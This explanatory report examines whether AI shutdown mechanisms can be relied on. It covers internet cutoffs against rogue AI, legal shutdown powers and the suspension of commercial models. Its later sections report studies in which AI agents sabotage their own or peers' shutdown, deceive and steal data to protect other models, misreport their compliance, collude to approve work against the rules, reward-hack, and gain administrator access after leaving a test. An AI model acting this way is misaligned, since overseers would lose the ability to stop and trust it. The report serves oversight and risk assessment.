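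A worldwide internet shutdown would aim to stop copies from spreading and coordinating, but the internet has few central points of failure. The United States might be able to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers are headquartered there. But stored records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, where networks connect, together with key groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic, though other routes would remain, including private networks and satellites.

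None of these internet measures would remove any copies. People would have to find and delete them afterwards, and organise that work without the internet. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* is somewhat more hopeful, arguing that partial disruption could help even if a complete shutdown is impractical. Its author, Ross Gruetzemacher, peer-reviewed Vermeer's study and draws on it heavily, so an assessor shouldn't count the two as independent sources where they agree.

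The third option is to use other AI programs against the rogue one. Some would compete with it for computing power, and others would find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative. A program with enough freedom to defeat a rogue AI might itself be hard to control. But it could have the use of whole data centres, while the rogue AI had to find machines wherever it could.

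Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not be effective against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, and that prevention therefore matters most. His analysis is preliminary and covers only the most extreme incidents. Still, a developer can't reasonably lower its risk estimate on the grounds that a government could shut down the internet. Nobody has shown that such a shutdown is feasible, let alone reliable, and the developer doesn't control it.

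### The damage from a wide cutoff

Even a cutoff at one site can harm people unconnected to the incident. As Vermeer told USA Today, shutting off a data centre stops everything running there, including other customers' work. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with US security agencies, advises organisations to assess how failures of AI agents might affect their operations. Customers who have done this can tell a developer what would break if the model stopped. A developer can also reduce the damage by running its riskiest evaluations on machines with their own power and network connections, so staff can cut off these machines without stopping anything else.

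The damage from a cutoff grows quickly with its scale. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* defines Class 2 containment as widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power. According to the paper, this would disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people and should be reserved for cases where humanity is about to lose control of its future. Even network cuts lasting only days could cause severe shortages, because supply chains depend on digital systems. Better reserves of food, medicine and backup power would reduce the harm from a cutoff and make leaders more willing to order one.

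The paper proposes using a class of containment once the damage from the incident roughly equals the damage the containment would cause. That threshold is too low when the alarm may be false or the cutoff may fail. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that the alarm is real, and a 40% chance that the cutoff would prevent the harm if it is. The cutoff would then prevent only 20% of the possible harm on average (0.5 × 0.4), so the possible harm would have to be at least five times the damage from the cutoff to justify using it. Even if officials were certain that the alarm was real, the harm would have to be at least two and a half times that damage. The paper does require extremely high confidence before a Class 2 shutdown, but concedes that this may be hard to obtain quickly.

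The damage a cutoff causes also reduces how much it can count as risk reduction. If a regional power cut would prevent an expected 4 units of harm but cause 3, the net reduction is 1 unit. The calculation should also include cuts triggered by false alarms, which cause the same 3 units of harm and prevent none.

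## Who can order a shutdown and whether they would

People who could order a cutoff might hesitate partly because of the damage it would cause. In the example of the company with the coding agent, the assumed probability that someone would decide to act was 0.8. Testing the shutdown command can't support that figure, because it depends on who may give the order and whether they would.

### Ability, authority and willingness

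A shutdown requires the technical ability to stop the system, the authority to order the shutdown, and someone willing to give the order. Each can exist without the others. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people interrupt dangerous machines, describes an escalator accident near Boston in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Anyone could press the marked stop button, but riders walked past for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

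The ability and the authority to shut down an AI system may belong to different people. An engineer may know the command but need a manager's permission to use it. A customer can stop using a model but can't stop the copies that serve other customers. A cloud provider can suspend an account, but its right to do so may depend on its contract or a court order. People with both the ability and the authority may still decide not to stop the system, as OpenAI's on-call staff did after the alert of 27 June.

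A risk case needs separate evidence of the ability, the authority and the willingness to shut a system down. Drills can demonstrate ability, and a law, a contract or a written delegation can establish authority. The best evidence of willingness is a record of past decisions, including those where someone could have stopped a system and chose not to.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

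To find out how often harmful AI systems get stopped, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit-run public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Its May 2026 snapshot contained 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. Perez set aside 80 to develop his coding rules and applied them to the other 1,400. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded every incident separately. Where they disagreed, Perez followed a procedure he had fixed before resolving the full set, and he decided the hard cases himself.

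The models first classified incidents by whether the AI system was central to the harm, which removed 187 and left 1,213. They then recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether a stop had been feasible. If a stop was feasible but nobody was in a position to use one, the models recorded whether technology or legal authority was missing.

| Outcome | Incidents | Share of 1,213 |
|---|---|---|
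| Someone or something stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 | 28% |
| The technology existed, but nobody had the legal authority | 506 | 42% |
| The technology was missing | 126 | 10% |

Perez reports that no stop occurred in 972 incidents, about 80% of the total. Someone could have used a stop in 340 of those, so only 632 incidents, or 52% of the total, lacked a usable stop. Legal authority was the missing element in 506 of those 632, or 80%.

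When a stop was available, someone used it about two times in five. That figure may not be a good substitute for the 0.8 assumed in the shutdown chain. In some of the unused cases, nobody may have noticed the problem in time, which is a failure of detection. The database also collects things that went wrong, so it is less likely to include a shutdown that prevented harm.

The finding about legal authority doesn't hold for AI agents. Among systems without a usable stop, the missing element was legal for 87% of non-agents but only 14% of agents. Of the 35 agents in this group, 30 lacked the technology. Even this is weak evidence about frontier models, because only six of those 30 were software agents and most of the rest were vehicles and robots. A car that can't recognise a hazard in time to brake has a different problem from a coding agent that nobody can trace. The snapshot also predates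 the July breach of Hugging Face.

The legal share depends partly on a coding convention. Perez counted deepfakes and similar content on online platforms as legal gaps, reasoning that they mainly lacked a legal duty and a cross-border remedy. He acknowledges that reliable screening of such content isn't technically feasible, and that a reader who gives this more weight would move many of these cases to the technical group. The coding was also uncertain. The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped a system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible, and no agreement figure exists for the split between legal and technical gaps. When Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, he changed five.

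The study's breakdown of who stopped the systems is more useful for a risk case. Automatic cutoffs inside the system accounted for only 32 of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers imposed 34. In most of the recorded stops, a person or an institution had to make a decision, which supports treating the decision as a separate step with its own chance of failure.

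### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its two most capable models. According to Perez, they were two versions of the same model. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

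On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive suspending access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. According to the headline of an Axios article that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down, but the withdrawal may have taken more or less time than that. To use the case as evidence of speed, an assessor would need the time of the order and the time of the last request that either model answered.

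The government based the suspension on a demonstrated way around the safeguards, but it disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It then trained a classifier to block the method. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The suspension ended access to the models, but Anthropic must have kept the weights, since it later brought the models back. The directive covered only two models from one company, and Anthropic argued that other public models had comparable abilities. Users also kept anything they had made with Fable 5 during its three days on the market.

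This was a real shutdown of a commercial model, so it is better evidence than a drill that a large developer can withdraw its best product on short notice. It provides little evidence about the rest of the shutdown chain, because Anthropic didn't have to find a misbehaving agent, trace its processes or stop it in the middle of an attack.

The case also shows that a developer may have to impose a broad cutoff if it lacks a narrower one. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have obeyed the directive and kept serving many of its customers. A developer that can cut off specific users or functions has a less disruptive option in an emergency, and its staff may be more willing to use it.

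The government's legal authority was less clear than its willingness to act. The directive is unpublished, and Perez reports that its legal basis is unstated. An executive order on advanced AI, signed a week earlier, doesn't specify who may order a halt. Anthropic complied but argued that the power to block unsafe deployments should rest on a transparent process set out in law. OpenAI also complied under protest when the government asked it to delay releasing GPT-5.6, although the request rested only on voluntary agreements. Counting on such intervention in a risk case would mean assuming that officials would again find a legal route and the developer would again obey.

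### The authority that existing laws provide

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company frameworks for governing AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something. Of those seven, only three apply to an AI system that is already running: the EU's AI Act, an older South Korean law on "intelligent informatization", and Vietnam's AI law.

The EU's rules for high-risk systems, which don't apply yet, require a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. The provider has to build this in, and the organisation using the system has to assign someone to oversee it, but no public authority may press the button. For general-purpose models such as Claude, the European Commission can instead require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher,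 for refusing. These powers govern whether a model stays on the market, and using them would be a slow way to stop an attack in progress.

South Korea's law goes further on paper, allowing the head of any central government agency to require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But Perez doubts the power could work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole government with no dedicated organisation to support it. In Vietnam, state agencies can require a temporary suspension after a serious incident.

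US law has no equivalent. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law gives the official who receives the report power to stop the model. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September covers internal controls and outside audits but not halting a system.

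No law in Perez's survey obliges the companies that share a deployment to cooperate in stopping it. He compares this with the response to the Conficker computer worm, which internet companies fought through a voluntary group from 2008. A participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A developer that rents computers from three cloud providers should therefore put the providers' duty to act in its contracts, along with a way to verify shutdown requests to keep an impostor from ordering a shutdown.

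### The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act

Two bipartisan bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would create an explicit federal power to order a shutdown. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act to the Secretary of Commerce.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
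| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing | A catastrophic risk is present or impending |
| Scope | Running models and access to them; halting training isn't on the list | Development, deployment and internal use |
| Duration | No limit stated | Up to 45 days for a provisional order; up to 90 for a final order, renewable |
| Duty to maintain a shutdown capability | Yes | Not explicit |
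| Verification | The company confirms, then the government checks | No specific provision |
| Fine for defying an order | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day per violation, with criminal penalties if wilful |

The Kill Switch Act would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems and offer them to others. These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out any order itself, and that the department would get no direct access to its servers.

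A covered incident can be unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. It can also be interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, or a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. The last three don't require any harm, so an order that can be issued only after an incident could still come before serious damage.

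The FRONTIER Act would allow the government to act earlier, but only against much larger dangers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says the government could suspend or restrict a model after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", and could issue provisional orders after a preliminary determination. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines this as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". A catastrophic risk involves the death of or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that developers would have to report a loss of control even if it did no harm, while the government could act only on large events.

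It isn't clear that either bill would have applied to the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased model, while the Kill Switch Act excludes structured testing and covers systems offered to third parties. The testing exclusion might not have applied, though, because the agents left the test and damaged a real company, and the bill defines red-teaming, one form of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. The FRONTIER Act would have required officials to find that a far greater harm was impending.

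Neither bill had become law by the start of December 2026. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast reported that the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, though its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted it passed before the current Congress ended in January. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could reach the House floor in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December his Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress begins has to start again. No official yet has the powers these bills would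 create, so a developer can't claim credit for them.

### What compliance would prove in a risk case

If the Kill Switch Act passed and the company with the coding agent complied, the company could state in its risk case that a shutdown mechanism exists and that an official may order its use. Compliance wouldn't prove that the mechanism works when triggered. The bill itself doesn't require drills, set a maximum failure rate or give a deadline for completing a shutdown, although the department could add such details when it writes the rules.

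The bill also forgives technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them, so a company could be in full compliance while its shutdown command was broken. The bill's required audits come after an order, when the government checks whether the company obeyed, so the first independent evidence of a fault might come during an emergency. California's executive order of 18 September 2026 calls for continuing independent checks, which would be more useful to a risk case if they included the shutdown command.

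A shutdown order also prevents less harm if it can be issued only after an incident. If an agent caused $20 million of damage a day for ten days, and nobody noticed any of the other triggers, the department could act only once the damage reached $100 million on the fifth day. A perfect shutdown at that moment would prevent half the harm. The order would probably come later, because companies would have up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The agent in the Medicare case completed its actions within about an hour, so an order that depended on such a report could have come too late to stop it.

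A legal power to order a shutdown could still help when a company detects a danger but won't stop its own system. In the event tree for the coding agent, this happens in 120 of 1,000 dangerous events. If officials ordered a shutdown in time in a quarter of those cases, and the later links worked as often as before, the chain's chance of success would rise from 41% to 44%. Even a quarter may be optimistic, since officials would rely largely on the company for information.

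Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, makes a stronger objection in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately to stop a cyber intrusion, and more likely that it would misuse the power. He also warns of "a false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum instead of competing to do better. The reporting period supports his doubts about speed. The department's rules would determine whether the minimum is too low, but a developer that cited compliance as proof of reliability would be making the mistake he describes.

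### The cost of stopping a widely used service

The people who order a shutdown face its downsides immediately, whether or not the alarm is real. If the shutdown works, they may never be able to show how much harm they prevented. They are therefore likely to hesitate even if they take the danger seriously, and they have more to lose when more customers depend on the model.

The Fable 5 suspension is only modest evidence that a company would accept those costs. The model had been public for three days, so few businesses could have come to rely on it, which was also true of Tay and Galactica. The suspension was also ordered by the government, so it doesn't show what Anthropic would have done on its own. It does show that Anthropic would keep its most capable models off the market for more than two weeks while disputing the government's reasons.

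Fines may not deter a very large company from defying a shutdown order. A company that earns $500 million a year from a model loses about $1.4 million in revenue for each day of a full shutdown, far less than the Kill Switch Act's maximum fine of $20 million a day for defying an order. At $20 billion a year, the loss is about $55 million a day, so the fine would cost less than obeying. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that the fine alone would secure compliance, though customers might also leave and the government could take the company to court. The FRONTIER Act's criminal penalties, which include up to ten years in prison for wilful violations, might matter more to the executives making the decision.

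Developers can make a shutdown less disruptive by preparing narrower measures, as the Fable 5 case suggests. The Kill Switch Act mentions moving operations that depend on a model to a backup system or an earlier version. If a hospital could continue on an older model, an engineer would have less reason to delay a shutdown. The developer would need to show that the backup works and that the older version doesn't have the same fault.

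Officials may be reluctant as well. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), in September President Donald Trump dismissed AI company leaders' calls for a slowdown and called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. But Trump's administration had ordered the suspension of Fable 5 in June, three days after its release. Its willingness to act seems to depend on the kind of danger, so an assessor shouldn't treat that order as evidence that it would act on a warning about loss of control.

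### The pauses of 2026 and Anthropic's changed pledge

Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their own work in 2026. In February, Anthropic rolled back part of the training of Mythos Preview after finding reward hacking. In April, it froze the environments it used for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Perez notes that the company disclosed neither step until August. Anthropic also stopped its cyber evaluations in July when it began searching its old records.

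In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments. Perez emphasises that development continued. Later that month, Axios reported that OpenAI had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

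These pauses delayed the companies in a competitive market, so they are better evidence of willingness than a promise. But they interrupted training, testing and internal work, and neither company switched off a service that millions of people were using. Managers who can take days to consider a pause may also react differently when an ambiguous alarm requires an immediate decision. An assessor could reasonably judge these companies more likely to halt a training run than to shut down a commercial model.

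Anthropic weakened its written commitment the same year. In February 2026, it removed from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Version 3.4 of the policy, from July, describes three situations that depend on what competitors are doing, and in two of them Anthropic commits to "delay AI development and deployment as needed".

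The April freeze came after Anthropic had dropped the pledge, so dropping it didn't mean the company would no longer pause. The old pledge was also about development, and no outside body could enforce it, so it could only ever have justified limited credit for an emergency shutdown. But the new wording makes the company's decision depend partly on its rivals. A risk case that relies on Anthropic pausing should specify the competitive conditions under which a pause is expected, and use a lower probability where the policy makes no commitment.

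None of the frontier safety frameworks that Perez examined, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, commits the developer to maintaining a way to interrupt a running model. Microsoft's more general *Responsible AI Standard*, from 2022, is closer to what an assessor needs because it calls for developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long each step would take to reach every place where the system runs. A developer could also name the people on each shift who may order a shutdown without further permission, specify the evidence on which they may act, and guarantee that nobody will be punished for a good-faith false alarm. Unannounced drills could test whether those people give the order when the evidence is unclear and the service has paying customers.

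## Whether an AI system can weaken its own shutdown

A shutdown command may fail even when an engineer is willing to give it. Developers can prepare for this by keeping a second way to stop the system, such as a power switch. The second method adds a lot of protection only if the two fail for different reasons. An AI system with enough access to the developer's computers could disable both, in which case the second method would add very little.

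### Two switches that fail together

Two safeguards are independent if the failure of one does not make the other more likely to fail. If two independent switches each fail once in 100 demands, they fail together once in 10,000 demands (0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose 10% of each switch's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as an expired password that both need. This common-cause failure happens once in 1,000 demands. The other failures still coincide now and then, so the chance that both switches fail is:

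0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108, or about once in 925 demands

The pair fails about eleven times as often as it would if the switches failed independently. Adding a third switch with the same weakness would hardly help, because all three would still fail together about once in 1,000 demands. Reducing shared failures from 10% to 1% would help far more, since two switches would then fail together only about once in 5,000 demands.

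Defence in depth means relying on several layers of protection. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to organise AI safety research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after they are built. It acknowledges that the areas overlap. A filter outside a language model, for example, can count as part of the AI system or as a control on it, depending on where someone draws the boundary. For a shutdown plan, the most useful boundary is the limit of the agent's access, so a monitor that the agent can edit isn't a separate layer, even if a different team owns it.

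Most common causes of safeguard failure, such as a power cut or a bad software update, are unrelated to why staff want to stop the system. Interference by an AI system is worse because it makes the safeguards fail when staff need them. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained administrator access and stored passwords. An agent with these could also disable a shutdown tool that depends on them.

### Why the average failure rate overstates the credit

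Suppose staff order every shutdown in time. In 95% of incidents the agent doesn't interfere, and the shutdown fails 2% of the time. In the other 5% it does interfere, and the shutdown fails 60% of the time. The average failure on demand is 4.9%:

(0.95 × 0.02) + (0.05 × 0.60) = 0.049

A developer could conclude that the shutdown prevents about 95% of the expected harm. That would be correct if both kinds of incident did equal harm, but an agent able to interfere with its shutdown may be able to do more damage elsewhere too. Suppose those incidents do 20 times as much harm. If an ordinary incident does 1 unit, the average harm without a shutdown is 1.95 units per incident (0.95 + 0.05 × 20). With the shutdown, 0.619 units remain:

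(0.95 × 0.02) + (0.05 × 20 × 0.60) = 0.619

The unmitigated fraction is 0.619 ÷ 1.95, or 0.32, so the shutdown prevents 68% of the expected harm. For the company with the coding agent, it would lower the risk from 10 in 1,000 to the equivalent of 3.2 in 1,000. The company claimed 2 in 1,000, so its figure would be too low even if detection and the decision to act were perfect.

The result depends heavily on how often agents interfere. This table keeps the other figures the same.

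| Share of incidents with interference | Average failure on demand | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 98% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 88% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 68% |
| 20% | 13.6% | 50% |

Few developers will have enough incidents to tell whether the share is 1% or 5%, yet that difference changes the harm prevented by 20 percentage points. Ordinary drills don't help, because they measure only the 2% failure rate. They can also lead developers to focus on the wrong failures. Eliminating every ordinary failure would raise the harm prevented from 68% to 69%, while halving the failure rate under interference would raise it to 84%. A risk case should therefore report the two failure rates separately.

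### The September 2026 sabotage study

On 23 September 2026, Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff published "Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems". They tested 17 models to see whether one AI agent would interfere with the shutdown of another. Financial Express reports interference in 38.3% of test runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% in control experiments.

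According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), a German summary of the press coverage, the researchers asked the agents only to examine their environment, so a shutdown would not interrupt any work. The researchers wanted to rule out the explanation that agents interfere because they put finishing a task ahead of shutting down.

The rate varied with the conditions:

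- Interference increased when more agents took part and when the shutdown was harder to reverse.
- An explicit instruction not to interfere reduced it but didn't eliminate it.
- It was less common when the agent facing shutdown was unfamiliar.
- It fell considerably across the models when the setting presented shutdown as routine.
- An unrelated task almost eliminated it, but the rate rose again when the task itself triggered the shutdown.

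The last result suggests that 38.3% is too high an estimate for a coding agent doing ordinary work. The figure is more worrying for a developer that assigns an AI agent to shut down other agents, because shutdown is then part of the agent's task. etailment also identifies delegating monitoring or shutdown to AI agents as the main weakness. A developer can avoid this by having a person, or a simple program with no AI model, give the final command.

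An instruction not to interfere deserves little credit by itself, because it only partly worked. The finding about reversibility may be more useful, since agents might interfere less if staff paused them and kept their data before deciding whether to delete anything, instead of deleting them immediately. A developer would need to test this on its own system before claiming credit for it.

Another team, at the University of California, Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, had already found similar behaviour, which they called "peer preservation". Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that models in their research used deception, data theft and sabotage to stop people from turning off other models. It also notes that many companies are starting to use one AI agent to supervise others. Because two teams have reported the behaviour, it is less likely to be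 an accident of one experiment.

### What a simulated shutdown can show

These results are good evidence that some models can interfere with a shutdown without anyone telling them to, but they don't provide either figure in the worked example. The 38.3% is the share of runs with interference in situations that researchers built around a shutdown, whereas the assumed 5% is the share of dangerous incidents that would involve interference. The 38.3% also isn't comparable to the 60% failure rate, because an attempt to interfere may not defeat a well-protected shutdown. Financial Express stresses that the study took place in controlled environments and doesn't show that today's systems would resist a real shutdown.

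The figure also averages 17 models, so it isn't an estimate for any one of them. A developer could repeat the test on its own model, with the instructions, permissions and tools the model uses in its actual work.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret an earlier test of this kind. In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave individual models a series of questions and told them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. Palisade counted a model as resisting if the model still managed to answer later questions. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that many models, when asked to explain themselves, acknowledged sabotaging the shutdown and said they had needed to complete the task. Others claimed to have followed their instructions when they had done the opposite.

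The exact rates are uncertain, even for the same test. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a repeat of Palisade's test in which OpenAI's o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000. The smaller sample, which has a 95% interval of 8% to 22%, could explain the difference.

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* argues that Palisade's test has too many confounders to provide compelling evidence of self-preservation, though it doesn't rule out that motive. A model told both to finish its questions and to allow a shutdown might just prioritise the wrong instruction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that evidence of some current systems resisting shutdown in some situations doesn't establish that future systems would resist when the result would be an existential catastrophe. It adds that most of the results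 for twelve of Palisade's models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

The agent's motive matters less in a risk case than in that debate. A shutdown that fails because an agent misunderstood its instructions does as much damage as one that fails because the agent was protecting itself. The motive does affect the remedy, since clearer instructions could fix a misunderstanding but might have little effect on an agent that interferes deliberately. The criticisms are good reasons not to use a test result as the probability of interference, but they don't justify assuming the probability is zero.

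A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In their funding proposal *Shutdown evaluations for AI agents*, Potvliege and Luyasu warn that such models may look more compliant than they would be in real use. They think the error runs only in this direction, which seems doubtful, because a model that takes an artificial situation for a puzzle might interfere more freely than it would in real use. Evidence that a model is poor at acting covertly could support a lower estimate of interference. Anthropic uses such evidence in its own safety arguments.

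### Dependence without intent

An AI system can weaken its own shutdown without interfering, if the developer relies on it to carry out the shutdown. If the developer's engineers use the model to sort alarms, search logs and write commands, then stopping it also removes the tools they would use to confirm that it has stopped. An engineer who expects this may hesitate to give the order.

Some developers already use AI for monitoring. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, OpenAI reports that a frontier model monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. At Anthropic, automated filters reduce the material to roughly 30 summaries a week for people to read. Using AI here is reasonable because no team could read everything the agents do. But a monitor and an agent that are similar models may share blind spots, so the developer shouldn't treat them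 as independent. The paper also lists collusion between the monitor and the agent as a recognised risk.

Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę* reports that researchers at Stanford and Georgia Tech tested ten models by having pairs of AI agents check each other's work. The rules let an agent approve work only after reading the complete log, but a message limit made it impossible to send the logs. In 94% of task sequences, agents colluded to approve work anyway. They had usually done the tasks correctly and would have lost their reward by following the rules, so the experiment gave them a strong incentive to cheat. Even so, a second agent's approval shouldn't count as independent evidence unless the developer can show that the agent examined the work.

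Safeguards can also weaken together over months, which *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* calls correlated control drift. Staff grant more exceptions to an agent's permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the number of reviewers unchanged as the agent produces more code. Each decision may be sensible by itself, but all of them reduce protection and respond to the same pressures, such as deadlines and fatigue from false alarms. In the two-switch example, drift would increase the share of failures common to both switches, even though neither had broken.

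The agent's own work can make this harder to notice. As it writes more of the company's code and tests, reviewers increasingly judge its new work against its old work. If the agent has a systematic bias, the tests may contain the same bias. The paper derives these patterns from public documents about a generic company and doesn't confirm that they occur in practice. They are good reasons to inspect a developer's records, but they can't justify deducting a specific amount from its credit.

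### Constraints on speed and dependence

The same paper requires oversight to act faster than the AI system, which is difficult when some agents work for hours or a whole day. It describes human review that comes about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. If the company's coding agent works for eight hours and the monitor examines the session only after it finishes, a dangerous action in the first minute could wait about eight and a half hours for review. The company could close this gap by stopping the agent from changing live software until a reviewer has checked the session.

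If an agent has caused harm by acting faster than its overseers, the paper requires the developer to halt it and review everything it did while they were behind. The developer must then repair the harm and change the system's design before restarting the agent. Adding a reviewer wouldn't be enough if the agent could still act faster than the larger team.

Under the constraint on dependencies, a deployment must never create one that prevents a safe rollback or an emergency shutdown. If a dependency has already prevented a shutdown and caused losses, the developer must stop or isolate the system by other means. The paper suggests terminating it at the infrastructure level, isolating the network or revoking credentials. The developer must remove the dependency before using the system again.

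Those fallbacks could have the same weakness as the original command. If AI-run software manages the network and issues the credentials, a fault in the AI could disable every fallback. The developer could instead prepare to switch to an older, trusted model or to people working without AI. According to the paper, developers have some ability to do this, but public documents don't identify who has the authority to order it.

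An assessor could test for hidden dependence on the agent by asking the company to work without it for a day. The company would have to detect a staged problem, contact its staff and restore its service. If an engineer has to switch the agent back on to complete any of these steps, the company has found a dependency that could delay a real shutdown.

### Controls outside the system's access

Developers can address much of this by putting the shutdown beyond the AI system's access. An agent can't disable a manual power switch through software if no software controls the switch. A shutdown command can also run on separate machines, under accounts the agent can't use. If these measures reduced the failure rate under interference from 60% to the ordinary 2%, the shutdown in the worked example would prevent 98% of the expected harm instead of 68%. Financial Express points out that nobody has shown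 that advanced AI would always get past a well-designed shutdown mechanism.

The reply is convincing for the switch, at least when the model runs in one place, but it doesn't cover the whole shutdown chain. Staff also have to know when to use the switch. If an agent can alter the logs, or if staff see only what an AI monitor passes on, they may not use the switch even though it works. The developer therefore has to protect the monitoring too. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* requires that people have access to critical monitoring data that hasn't been filtered by automated systems alone, and that developers maintain monitoring tools independently of the system they monitor.

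To show that the controls are independent, a developer could start by listing every account, program and person able to block or change a shutdown, then show that the agent can't reach any of them, even through other agents. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety properties often don't carry over from individual agents to groups. For example, an agent without access to the shutdown tool might ask an agent with access to use it. The list should also include software that the agent writes, because an engineer could install that code on the protected machines without noticing a fault in it.

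An access list shows only how the developer believes the system works, so someone needs to test the system itself. Independent testers could use the agent's permissions to try to prevent a shutdown on an isolated copy of the real system, then report how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. If every attempt failed, that would be weaker evidence than the same number of successful shutdown drills against random faults, because an AI system might try something the testers hadn't considered. For the same reason, 59 failed attempts wouldn't establish a 5% upper limit on the AI system's chance of success.

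Records kept over time would help an assessor see whether the separation lasts. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* recommends tracking how much activity the monitors cover, how long staff take to respond to an alert, and how many exceptions there are to the agent's restrictions and how old they are. It suggests publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence, since the details could help an attacker. Financial Express reports that Jason Goldman, one of four experts advising California on emergency shutdowns, has asked who would verify that a company can shut down its model.

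Without such evidence, an assessor could assume that every attempt at interference succeeds. In the worked example, the shutdown would then prevent 48% of the expected harm, even though it works in 98% of ordinary incidents.

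## How Anthropic and OpenAI count emergency response in their safety arguments

The company with the coding agent is fictional, but Anthropic has made a similar argument about its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August describes the company's position as of 15 July. The report's section on misalignment mainly concerns two models, Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2 that Anthropic doesn't plan to release.

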